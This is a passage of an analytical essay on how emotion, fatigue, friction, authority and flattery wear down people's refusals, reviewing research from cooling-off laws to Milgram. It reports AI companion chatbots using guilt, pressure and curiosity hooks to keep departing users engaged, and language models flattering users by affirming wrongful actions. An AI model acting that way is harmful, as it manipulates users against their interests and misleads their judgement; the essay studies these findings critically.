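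These results come from the 139 players who reacted as intended, by becoming aroused in the exciting and frustrating versions or staying calm in the calm one. The effect was weaker among the others. Leaving people out after random assignment makes the groups less comparable, since people who stay calm during a game may also be slow to buy things. The players also gave hypothetical answers and spent none of their own money.

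Kircanski and colleagues expected arousal to affect older people more, but found no significant difference in its effect between age groups. Older players reported a greater intention to buy in every condition, including the calm one, but this age gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for cognitive test scores. An early account, Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that emotionally aroused older adults may be more susceptible to scammers than younger people. Readers could take that to mean that emotion affects older people more, which the published analysis doesn't support. Similarly, *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* reports that older adults were more inclined to believe emotional pleas, but that old and young gave similar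 sums (about $31) to murderers who were lying.

The type of emotion matters as well as its strength. Kircanski and colleagues cite earlier work in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, while fear had the opposite effect. Losing a few dollars to the sound of booing is more likely to annoy people than frighten them, so the experiment provides little evidence about the woman with the phone call.

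### When refusing hurts

An emotion can also change a decision by making it unpleasant to say no. Suppose a magazine subscription costs £20 more than it is worth to a householder. He would normally refuse it, but the salesman is sitting in his living room looking hurt, and the householder would pay £30 to end the visit. By his own reckoning, signing leaves him £10 better off, even though he knows the subscription is overpriced. Once the salesman has gone, the householder no longer benefits from having ended the visit, but he still has the overpriced subscription.

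The US Federal Trade Commission heard many such stories at its 1971 hearings on door-to-door selling. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) quotes a witness who said that a salesman could make a consumer feel so guilty about refusing that she would buy something she knew she didn't want or need and couldn't afford.

Software can now attempt something similar. AI companion apps offer chatbots, mostly built on large language models, marketed as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. Most of the companies behind them earn more when people use the app for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what the chatbots do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

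For the audit, the researchers had a language model play the user in six popular apps. After four exchanges with each chatbot, it said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. In five apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained what they counted as emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

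The classification was fairly broad, and its largest category was making the user feel that he was leaving too soon, which friends often do too. The audit also can't show that a company designed its chatbot to behave this way. On Character.ai, for example, users have created millions of characters, and a user may have written a clingy one. A company that profits from the behaviour and leaves it in place still bears some responsibility, particularly on Klenk's view that manipulation is a kind of negligence.

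De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using a companion app that replied that way.

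| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's headline claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" holds for the number of messages people sent, but the time they spent rose about sixfold at most, a gain of 82 seconds. The comparison probably also exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because the neutral reply closed the conversation, while a promise of one more thing invites the user to ask what it is. A harmless question might also have kept people for a minute,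 but the researchers didn't test one.

Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the chatbot promised one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This suggests that annoyed users wrote a short protest and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect, even when the chatbot said it existed only for the user. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had stayed may have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

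The conversations suggest that people also stayed out of politeness. Among a sample of people who wrote back, about 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. To the extent that the guilt trip worked, it seems to have done so by making an abrupt exit feel rude. An app that measured engagement in minutes would have counted all of these exchanges.

The promise of one more thing kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but were no more likely to say they would quit the app. Complaints and cancellations will therefore tend to reveal needy or threatening chatbots and miss those that use curiosity.

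### Attachment to chatbots

Jessie was a stranger to the participants, so the experiments can't show how a guilt trip affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. Some manipulation evidently works without a bond between user and chatbot, but ten extra minutes is too short to test what a bond would add.

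Some users seem to care a great deal about their companion chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, though people can grieve for a lost feature without being addicted to it. It is much less clear that such feelings amount to attachment as psychologists use the word for human relationships, or that heavy use amounts to addiction. Studies define and measure both in different ways, and there are too few long-term and experimental studies to establish cause and effect. Heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it, and there is some evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness.

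### When the feeling fits the facts

People should not ignore their feelings when judging requests, because visceral factors are usually useful, as Loewenstein himself stresses. Children born without the ability to feel pain need constant watching because no pain makes them stop when they hurt themselves. A mother who felt nothing on hearing of her son's accident would be worse at judging what to do.

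A better test is Noggle's standard for emotions, which is that a feeling should suit the situation in kind and strength. If a doctor truthfully warns a man that his blood pressure puts him at serious risk of a stroke, his fear passes the test, just as a smoker's does. But a salesman could give the same true warning to sell a useless supplement. The fear would still suit the danger, so the man also needs to ask whether saying yes would make him safer.

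In the invented emergency, the woman is afraid because she falsely believes her son is in trouble. A mother ought to be alarmed by that, so telling her to be less emotional is poor advice. She needs to ring her son to check whether the story is true.

A guilt trip can work without any false belief. If a man tells a friend that he will be miserable if she leaves a party, he may be telling the truth. But guilt is appropriate only if she is doing something wrong, and people are normally entitled to go home. This is harder to judge when a lonely father tells his daughter that she never visits, because whether he is manipulating her or making a fair complaint depends on what she owes him. A chatbot that says it needs its user is also making a factual claim about itself, and its own words are poor evidence for that claim.

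True information can also make people feel more or less strongly than the facts warrant. Loewenstein notes that people buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, when the risk, if it has changed at all, is probably at a low point. Purchases of flood and earthquake insurance also depend more on whether people's friends have been through a disaster than on whether their neighbours have, though the neighbours live in the same danger zone. An insurer who advertises truthfully the week after an earthquake still profits from fear that is out of proportion to the risk.

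Frightening people doesn't reliably change their behaviour for long. In a 1953 experiment, people heard a mildly, moderately or strongly frightening lecture about dental hygiene. Immediately afterwards, those who heard the more frightening lectures were more vigilant about their teeth. A week later the order had reversed, and the most frightening lecture had the least effect on behaviour. Loewenstein suggests that the fear was hard to recall, while others explain such results as a defensive reaction to being frightened. One old experiment can't settle the matter, but it suggests why fear may be more useful to a fraudster than to a dentist, who needs people to keep brushing for years. The caller only needs the woman to stay frightened until she has sent the money.

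### Cooling-off periods

If strong feelings fade, giving people time to change their minds should undo some of the damage. Many countries have put this into law. The FTC's rule gives American buyers three business days to cancel door-to-door purchases above $25. According to *Cooling-off Period*, from the direct-selling trade body WFDSA, consumers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason from contracts made at a distance or away from business premises.

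People seldom use these rights. Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period. Of the sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. Telling people in person may well help, but sellers who do so could differ in other ways, and all the answers are sellers' own reports. Even with spoken notice, cancellations were rare enough that Sovern doubted the right deters bad selling. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the cooling-off period had cost them little or nothing.

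A low cancellation rate could also mean that most buyers are content or that sellers behave better when buyers can cancel. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* attributes the low rate for retirement-village and building contracts to a process so long that people with doubts drop out before they sign. But unhappy buyers often fail to cancel. At the 1971 hearings, a witness from Michigan, which already had a cooling-off law, described 68 complaints about door-to-door sales. The buyer had asked to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases.

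A three-day right to cancel most helps someone who bought in a burst of excitement. It also helps the householder who signed to get rid of the salesman, because posting a letter is easier than refusing a man to his face. But a buyer who believes something false about the product may not find out within three days, and the right is worthless if the seller has disappeared. One man told the hearings that he had agreed to a magazine subscription because it was the only way to get the salesman out of the house. When he later tried to visit the company's office, he found that it didn't exist.

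The buyer also has to act to cancel. When Congress debated the cooling-off period for loans secured on people's homes, the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the transaction, but the final bill replaced this with a right to cancel afterwards. The House version would have given a borrower three days to think before he had to say yes again, whereas to cancel under the final law he has to notice the right, reconsider, and undo an agreement he has already made. A model statute that the National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970 would have gone further than the House version. It would have made sales away from the seller's premises binding only if the buyer later confirmed them in writing, so a buyer who had signed just to end the visit could have escaped the contract by doing nothing.

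## How fatigue and repeated requests wear down refusal

The householder who signed to get rid of a salesman may have been wide awake and just tired of saying no. A three-hour visit could have worn him down in other ways too. By eleven at night he might have been short of sleep, or tired from following the salesman's figures. He might also have heard the question so often that he had stopped listening to it.

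People use "fatigue" for four things that affect decisions differently. Lack of sleep makes a person less alert and worse at reasoning. Long mental work seems mainly to make people less willing to try. Habituation, the fading of a response to something repeated, can be specific to one kind of prompt, so someone who clicks through every cookie notice unread may still read a contract closely. The effort of refusing is a burden but doesn't impair judgment, so giving in to avoid it can be reasonable, as it may have been for the nagged parent.

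### Lack of sleep

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, tested whether tired people would sign a false statement about themselves. They had 88 American students do computer tasks in the laboratory and repeatedly warned them never to press the Escape key, because it could destroy the study's data. An accidental press was very unlikely, because the key sits in a corner of the keyboard and a researcher was watching.

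About a week later the students came back at ten in the evening. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, and the other half stayed awake all night under supervision. In the morning each student received a written summary of their time in the laboratory, which falsely claimed that they had pressed the Escape key on the first visit. The researchers asked the students to type their names to confirm it. Anyone who refused saw the statement again and was asked a second time to sign.

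| | Slept | Stayed awake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Signed at the first or second request | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

The paper's headline figure is an odds ratio: the odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high without sleep. Odds are the number who signed divided by the number who didn't. The share of students who signed was 2.75 times as large without sleep. Because the study had so few students, the true size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.7 to 11.8.

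The second request also had a large effect. Nine more students who had slept and eight more who hadn't complied after being asked again, so asking rested students twice had most of the effect of asking sleepless students once.

Frenda and colleagues suggest that sleep loss makes people worse at foreseeing consequences, holding back impulses and resisting suggestion. It had a bigger effect on students who had earlier given quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles. Mood doesn't seem to explain the results, because students who signed reported much the same feelings as those who refused. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain them either, since only two students failed a comprehension check and leaving them out changed nothing.

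The student who signed may or may not have believed the accusation. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, describe two ways tiredness could produce a false confession. The suspect may know he is innocent and sign to end the questioning, or he may become confused enough to think he did it. Some evidence suggests that tired people's memories are easier to mislead. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, gave people misleading information about something they had witnessed. Young adults who had missed a night's sleep were more likely than rested ones to include it in their accounts. The same was true of adults and teenagers allowed only five hours in bed for seven nights, which is much more common.

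Frenda and colleagues asked nobody to sign a true accusation, so their results can't show whether sleep loss made the students worse at telling true accusations from false ones or only made them more willing to sign. They acknowledge that sleep loss might increase true confessions as well. They also note that the students didn't know what would happen if they signed. A murder suspect would know much more about the consequences, which might make him more careful.

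In real cases, false confessions often follow long interrogations. Danial Williams, a US sailor, falsely confessed to a murder between five and six in the morning after 11 hours of questioning. But he had also faced 11 hours of pressure, so cases like his can't isolate the effect of sleep loss. Krizan and Curran call the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary and say nobody has yet established how tired a person has to be for fatigue to have an effect.

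Researchers also point out that people's sense of how sleepy they are doesn't perfectly match how badly they are performing. In the Escape-key experiment, students who rated themselves as very sleepy had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whether or not they had slept. Feeling very sleepy is therefore a good reason to put off a decision until the next day, but feeling fine after a bad night is only a weak reason to go ahead.

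### Tiredness from mental work

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In their most famous experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than students who were allowed to eat the chocolate.

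If the theory were right, a seller could weaken a customer's resistance just by making him concentrate or choose between colours for ten minutes. Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support something like this. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) gives their combined effect as d = 0.62, where d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, this means that the average rested person does better than about 73% of depleted people. But small experiments are more likely to be published when they find large effects, and another team's correction for this brought the estimate close to zero.

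Researchers then began running the same preregistered experiment in many laboratories. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found an effect of d = 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a commentary, Dang (2016) objected that the replication's first task wasn't tiring enough. In the original version, people first got used to crossing out every letter "e" and then had to override the habit by following complicated rules. The replication left out the habit-forming stage.

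*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) used a different pair of tasks and found a slightly larger effect. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, the effect was statistically significant but tiny (d = 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding participants who might have answered at random).

The largest test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), came out the same year. Experts in the field suggested tasks, and the participating laboratories helped choose between them. Some participants did the letter-crossing task, including the habit-forming stage, and then tried unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote a story under awkward restrictions and then answered questions that required careful estimates. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. The planned analysis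 left out 30% of participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was significant at d = 0.08, but still far too small to be much use in selling.

Defenders of the theory say that these studies failed to tire people out and so never tested it. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the 36-laboratory project is evidence neither for nor against the theory. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, says that experiments seldom fail once participants are actually depleted. He may be right, but this defense needs a measure of depletion that doesn't depend on the result, because otherwise any failed experiment could be blamed on participants not being depleted. Vohs and colleagues did find a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but that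 analysis was exploratory, and people who say they are tired may differ from the rest in other ways.

A longer first task has produced a clearer result. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had some participants spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required looking away from a signal that naturally draws the eye. Everyone then had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 participants, those who had done the demanding task performed worse. The effect size (d) was between 0.31 and 0.35 and barely varied from one sample to another.

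Baumeister takes this as vindication. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the result but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. He argues that it doesn't validate the hundreds of older experiments that used a few minutes of effort, including those on impulse buying, and that researchers would have to test each claim again. The same goes for "decision fatigue", which he regards as ego depletion under a newer name.

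Despite their papers' contrasting titles, both men now think the effort has to be long or intense to have an effect, and both cite evidence that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on. Inzlicht has the stronger case that ten minutes of self-control does not leave people noticeably easier to persuade. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review on the other side, describes the effect as well replicated, but it also stresses longer and stronger tasks.

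Inzlicht and Baumeister seem close to agreeing on whether tired people can't make an effort or won't. Inzlicht says the main theories of fatigue concern willingness. Baumeister now describes the self as conserving energy, because depleted people could still do well when he offered them an incentive, though they were more tired afterwards. If so, tired people can still check a request when they know it matters, much as people were more careful with false crime reports when offered a cash bonus.

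None of this evidence measures whether tired people agree to bad requests. Failing to hold back a key press is different from agreeing to a subscription. The evidence on antibiotics is more relevant, since a doctor who prescribes them is often giving in to a patient, but patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early.

### The parole judges

The same problem affects the best-known field study of tired decision-makers, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger and colleagues examined rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of prisoners who got a favourable ruling fell steadily during each session and recovered after the judges took a break to eat. The researchers suggested that making repeated rulings wore the judges down, so they fell back on the easier choice of leaving things as they were.

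In a reply published the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers tended to come at the end of a session, and they were less likely to succeed whatever the time of day. Suppose the first seven prisoners in a session have lawyers and a 50% chance of success, while the last three have no lawyer and a 10% chance. The success rate would fall from 50% to 10% during the session even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they had allowed for legal representation.

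Andreas Glöckner later suggested that sensible planning could also explain the decline in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear more of the quick refusals then. The original data can't rule this out, because nobody assigned cases to times at random.

The study is therefore weak evidence that fatigue changes judgments. Even if the original explanation were right, it would be an awkward example of manipulation, because the judges became more likely to say no. If tired people choose whatever takes the least effort, tiredness helps a manipulator only when agreeing is easier than refusing.

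There is firm evidence that lack of sleep impairs thinking, but only a few experiments have tested whether it makes people more likely to sign false statements. Half an hour or more of hard mental work has a moderate and recently replicated effect on laboratory tests of self-control, while a few minutes has little or none. The effects of habituation and friction don't depend on whether mental work weakens self-control.

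### Prompts that people stop reading

Someone who sees dozens of near-identical prompts a week soon learns which button closes them. After that, they may press it without reading, even when well rested.

The person in the first section's worked example accepts 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones when he reads them. If he gets into the habit of reading only one in five and clicking "accept" on the rest, he will accept 98% of the good requests and 82% of the bad ones. His d′ will fall from 2.56 to about 1.1, and his threshold c will drop from 0 to about −1.5. If his habit were to click "reject" instead, he would accept 18% of the good requests and 2% of the bad ones. His d′ would be just as low, but c would be about +1.5. Whoever designs the prompt has a good deal of control over which habit he learns.

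Cookie notices are the obvious example. In Europe, websites generally have to ask before storing information on a visitor's device to track them, and most ask with a pop-up. Ruohonen and colleagues note that critics find frequent technical violations of the consent rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that people seldom understand what they are agreeing to even when a site complies.

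Repetition can also wear down someone who reads every prompt. Many sites remember a yes and ask again after a no. If a person has a chance p of accepting each time, through a slip or a moment's impatience, then the chance that he has accepted at least once after n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, the chance that he accepts at least once reaches 64% after 20 prompts, though he refuses 19 out of 20 on average. The formula is too simple because it assumes that his chance of accepting never changes. Someone with firm views may never accept, while growing annoyance may make someone else more likely to. For the students accused of pressing the Escape key, the formula uses the share who signed at the first request to predict that 33% of the rested group and 75% of the sleepless group would sign by the second. The actual figures were 39% and 68%, and in groups of 44 those differences from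 the predictions could easily be due to chance.

### When refusing costs more than it is worth

Friction is the time and effort a choice takes. Suppose a man can accept a cookie notice in one second but needs ten to find how to refuse it. If he values his time at £12 an hour, the extra nine seconds cost him 3p. He dislikes tracking but values avoiding it on one site at only 2p, so he accepts without having misunderstood the request or made a mistake.

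If he meets 50 such notices a week, refusing them all would take an extra six and a half hours a year. Accepting is sensible, but if both buttons took one second, he would refuse, keep the 2p each time and be better off. The website's operator chose to make refusing take nine seconds longer. Its records will show that he consented to everything, though he would have refused everything had refusing been as easy.

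He may also be undervaluing each refusal. One site learns very little from knowing he read an article about back pain. But a company that combines his visits to a hundred sites might work out that he is ill, and he never had a chance to refuse that in a single request.

A customer with a £9-a-month phone insurance subscription decides that he doesn't need it, but cancelling means an hour on the telephone. Waiting until tomorrow costs him about 30p and saves him an hour tonight. That choice is hard to fault on any particular evening, but if he makes it every evening for a year, he pays £108 for a policy he doesn't want.

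Experiments suggest that even a little friction can make people less likely to refuse. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that few consent pop-ups on popular British websites met even the minimum requirements they drew from European law. They then ran a small field experiment that showed people different pop-ups as they browsed. Moving the option to refuse everything off the first screen made people more likely to consent, while adding more detailed choices to that screen made them less likely to. Whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat in a banner made no clear difference, so the extra step seems to have mattered more than the interruption.

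For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value. Some people had a plain choice between accepting and declining. In a mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and declining took extra steps. An aggressive version also made people wait through screens of information before they could decline. The mild design produced a much higher acceptance rate than the plain choice, and the aggressive design raised it further.

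People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. The extra steps were the same for everyone, so lost time alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Some people may have misread the recommendation or missed the way out. The aggressive design made people angry, while the mild one caused little backlash, so a company that wants to keep its customers may do better with mild friction. Similarly, the companion chatbot that promised one more thing kept people from leaving without making them want to quit the app.

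The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had signed people up to Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and had made it needlessly hard to cancel. According to the FTC, Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether the cancellation process had broken the law. It agreed to pay a penalty, refund customers, show shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling easy.

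The European Commission proposed something similar for cookie notices in November 2025. Websites would have to let visitors refuse with a single click, and would have to wait some months before asking again. In the examples above, the first rule would remove the nine seconds and the second would reduce n. People could also state a preference once, in their browser, and most websites would have to respect it, though news publishers would be exempt.

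A browser setting would reduce habituation because people would answer one question instead of thousands, and might read it. But many people never change default settings, so browser makers would gain much of the influence that websites now have over the answer.

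## How authority, awkwardness and flattery lower scrutiny

Refusing a manager, a police officer or a friend can have much worse consequences than the nine seconds lost in refusing a cookie notice, because it may change what they think of the person who refuses.

Suppose a junior accountant gets a call from a man who says he is her company's finance director and needs a confidential payment made today. She may assume a director knows what he is doing, and skip her usual checks. She may have doubts but pay anyway, because it would be embarrassing to ask a director to prove who he is. Or he may tell her he chose her because she has the best judgment in the department, and she may take the praise as a sign that she is judging this request well too.

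If someone relies on a caller's rank instead of checking the request, she becomes worse at telling genuine requests from fraudulent ones. Embarrassment doesn't impair that ability, but it makes her willing to pay on weaker evidence that the request is genuine. Flattery makes her more confident in a judgment nobody has tested, so she sees less need for a second opinion.

### When deferring makes sense

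People often have to rely on authority. A patient who can't read a scan will usually do better to accept the radiologist's reading than to go by his own impression. A company would get little done if its staff re-examined every instruction. Deferring to someone works well when they know more, have no strong reason to mislead and are who they seem to be. A manipulator only has to make these conditions appear to hold.

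A sign of authority, such as a familiar face on a video call, is good evidence if it accompanies genuine requests much more often than fraudulent ones:

odds of fraud given the sign = odds of fraud beforehand × (share of fraudulent requests with the sign ÷ share of genuine requests with the sign)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten unusual payment requests at a company is fraudulent, and that the director appears on video for half of the genuine ones. While video calls are hard to fake, only one fraud in a thousand includes one, so when the accountant sees the director on video, the chance of fraud falls to about 1 in 4,500. If faking becomes easy enough that half of all frauds include a video call, the chance of fraud is still one in ten after she sees him. If she keeps approving requests on the strength of a video call, as she safely did for years, one in ten of those payments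 will go to a criminal.

In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup fell for a forgery of this kind. According to police accounts, he suspected phishing when he received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. He then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues he recognised. They were AI-generated fakes, and he transferred millions of dollars to the fraudsters.

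The employee's first suspicion was right, but he stopped doubting the message after the call. Seeing several familiar faces is little better evidence than seeing one if a single forger could have produced them all, even though they seem to confirm one another. The people who sent the message also controlled the call, so the call couldn't confirm the message. Seniority may also have discouraged him from checking, since few employees would ask a financial officer to prove his identity in front of colleagues.

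### Milgram's obedience experiments

The Arup employee thought he was making a legitimate payment, but Stanley Milgram's experiments, first published in 1963, seemed to show that people will follow authority even when they can see the request is harmful. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory task, and to increase the voltage each time. The other man was working with the experimenter, and the shocks weren't real. In the standard version, 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram took this as evidence that people submit thoughtlessly to those in charge.

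Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's procedure in 2006 and published the results in 2009. To protect his 70 participants, he stopped at 150 volts, where they first heard the learner protest. In Milgram's data, 79% of those who went past that point continued to the end, so willingness to go past it roughly predicts who would have finished. Burger found obedience only slightly lower than Milgram had 45 years earlier. His estimate assumes that people who pass 150 volts today would behave as Milgram's volunteers did, which his experiment couldn't test.

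Milgram's reports have drawn heavy criticism. The writer Gina Perry argues that he left out ways in which the experimenter steered volunteers towards obeying, and suppressed versions of the study in which they disobeyed. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney still think the basic effect is real, because later studies with a similar structure also found people going along with harmful instructions, but they disagree with Milgram about why it happens.

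When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used a series of set phrases, beginning with a polite "Please continue" and ending with "You have no choice, you must continue". The more a phrase resembled an order, the less likely people were to comply. This is weak evidence on its own, because only people who had already resisted the milder phrases heard the order. But Haslam and colleagues compared the phrases in a controlled experiment, and the one that worked best told participants that the experiment required them to continue. In their view, Milgram's volunteers carried on because they identified with the experimenter and thought his research worthwhile. This would also explain why fewer people continued to the end when the experimenter was out of the room or when the learner was a friend or relative.

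Interviews with Milgram's volunteers after the experiment complicate this account. Many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and relatively few mentioned a commitment to him or to science. Haslam and Reicher argue in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that these answers are consistent with their explanation. Hollander and Turowetz, who had analysed the interviews, replied in *Multiple compliant processes* (2018) that people complied for more than one reason. That seems the safer conclusion, though a man who has just given what he thought were dangerous shocks has an obvious motive to say he trusted the person in charge.

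People who are wary of orders can still be manipulated through their trust or their wish to help. A volunteer who trusts the experimenter to keep everyone safe leaves the safety checks to him, and one who wants to help science may not feel any pressure. Similarly, an accountant might resist a bullying director but help a courteous one who says the company's future depends on a confidential deal.

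### The embarrassment of refusing

Milgram's experiments are an uncertain guide to ordinary requests, because the experimenter kept urging people who objected to go on, and the harm seemed to fall on someone else. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested how people respond to a polite request that intrudes on their own privacy. An undergraduate experimenter in ordinary clothes asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". Other students in the same laboratory only imagined the request.

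Of the 103 students who were actually asked to hand over their phones, 100 did. Only 28% of the others thought they would comply, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. More than half of the students who were actually asked complied without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked what the request was for.

Trust doesn't easily explain the gap, though some of these students may have trusted a university researcher, perhaps rightly. The students who imagined the request had the same experimenter in front of them. Those who received the request also felt less free to refuse it, rating their freedom at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, while the others expected it to be 4.1.

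In a second experiment, the researchers told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their payment.

| | Handed over the phone | Predicted that they would |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 97% | 28% |
| Second experiment, no notice | 90% | 12% |
| Second experiment, told they could refuse | 83% | 30% |

The fall from 90% to 83% was small enough to be due to chance. Yet 81% of those who received the notice understood that they could refuse without penalty. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, and that telling them their rights doesn't remove the awkwardness of using them.

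Refusing seems to take more effort than agreeing, even for trivial requests. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* reports that, in most of the languages studied, people usually granted everyday requests without speaking. They put 73 of 75 refusals into words. A student asked for her phone can hand it over in silence, but to refuse she has to find words that won't sound like an accusation.

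Drivers also agree to police searches more often than people expect. Los Angeles police records for six months of 2006 show that all but three of the 16,228 drivers whom officers asked for permission to search agreed. People offered a bonus for a close guess put the rate at 65% on average. Drivers have more to fear from a police officer than students have from an experimenter, so embarrassment probably explains only part of their compliance.

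Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, studied the question again with other kinds of search and a wider range of people. Again, those who faced the request felt less free than observers expected. They also reported acting more mindlessly than observers predicted, which suggests that some of them never weighed the request. Awkwardness can't fully explain why those people complied, and a habit of cooperating with whoever is in charge may matter more.

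### When approval feels like evidence

People care what others think of them partly because other people's opinions are informative. A student learns something about her essay from a demanding teacher's praise, because the teacher often withholds it. She learns almost nothing from the praise of someone who likes every essay, but that praise may feel just as good.

Chatbots tend to give approval freely. Researchers used to measure sycophancy mainly by whether a chatbot agreed with false statements of fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this while contradicting the user, for instance by telling someone who thinks he did wrong that he did what was right for him.

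Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 disputes, readers had voted that the person was. Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers calculated

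action endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + replies that declined to affirm).

On average, the models affirmed the user's actions in 51% of the Reddit disputes and for 47% of the harmful acts. On general advice, humans affirmed 39% of the time, and the models' reported rate was 48% higher. The paper's main finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

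These percentages are almost certainly percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the paper's chart of the general-advice results, in which the lowest-scoring model is 38 points above the human rate, at 77%. A rate 48% higher than 39% in the ordinary sense would be only 58%, which is below every model tested. Adding 48 points gives 87%, more than twice the human rate. The headline figure therefore probably understates the gap on general advice. (It may simply be the average of 48, 51 and 47.)

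The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The rate excludes replies that took no clear side, so for the typical model it covers only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero only because the researchers chose disputes in which the vote had gone against the poster. Some readers will have taken the poster's side, so a single human adviser wouldn't score zero. However, Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared the models with paid online workers.

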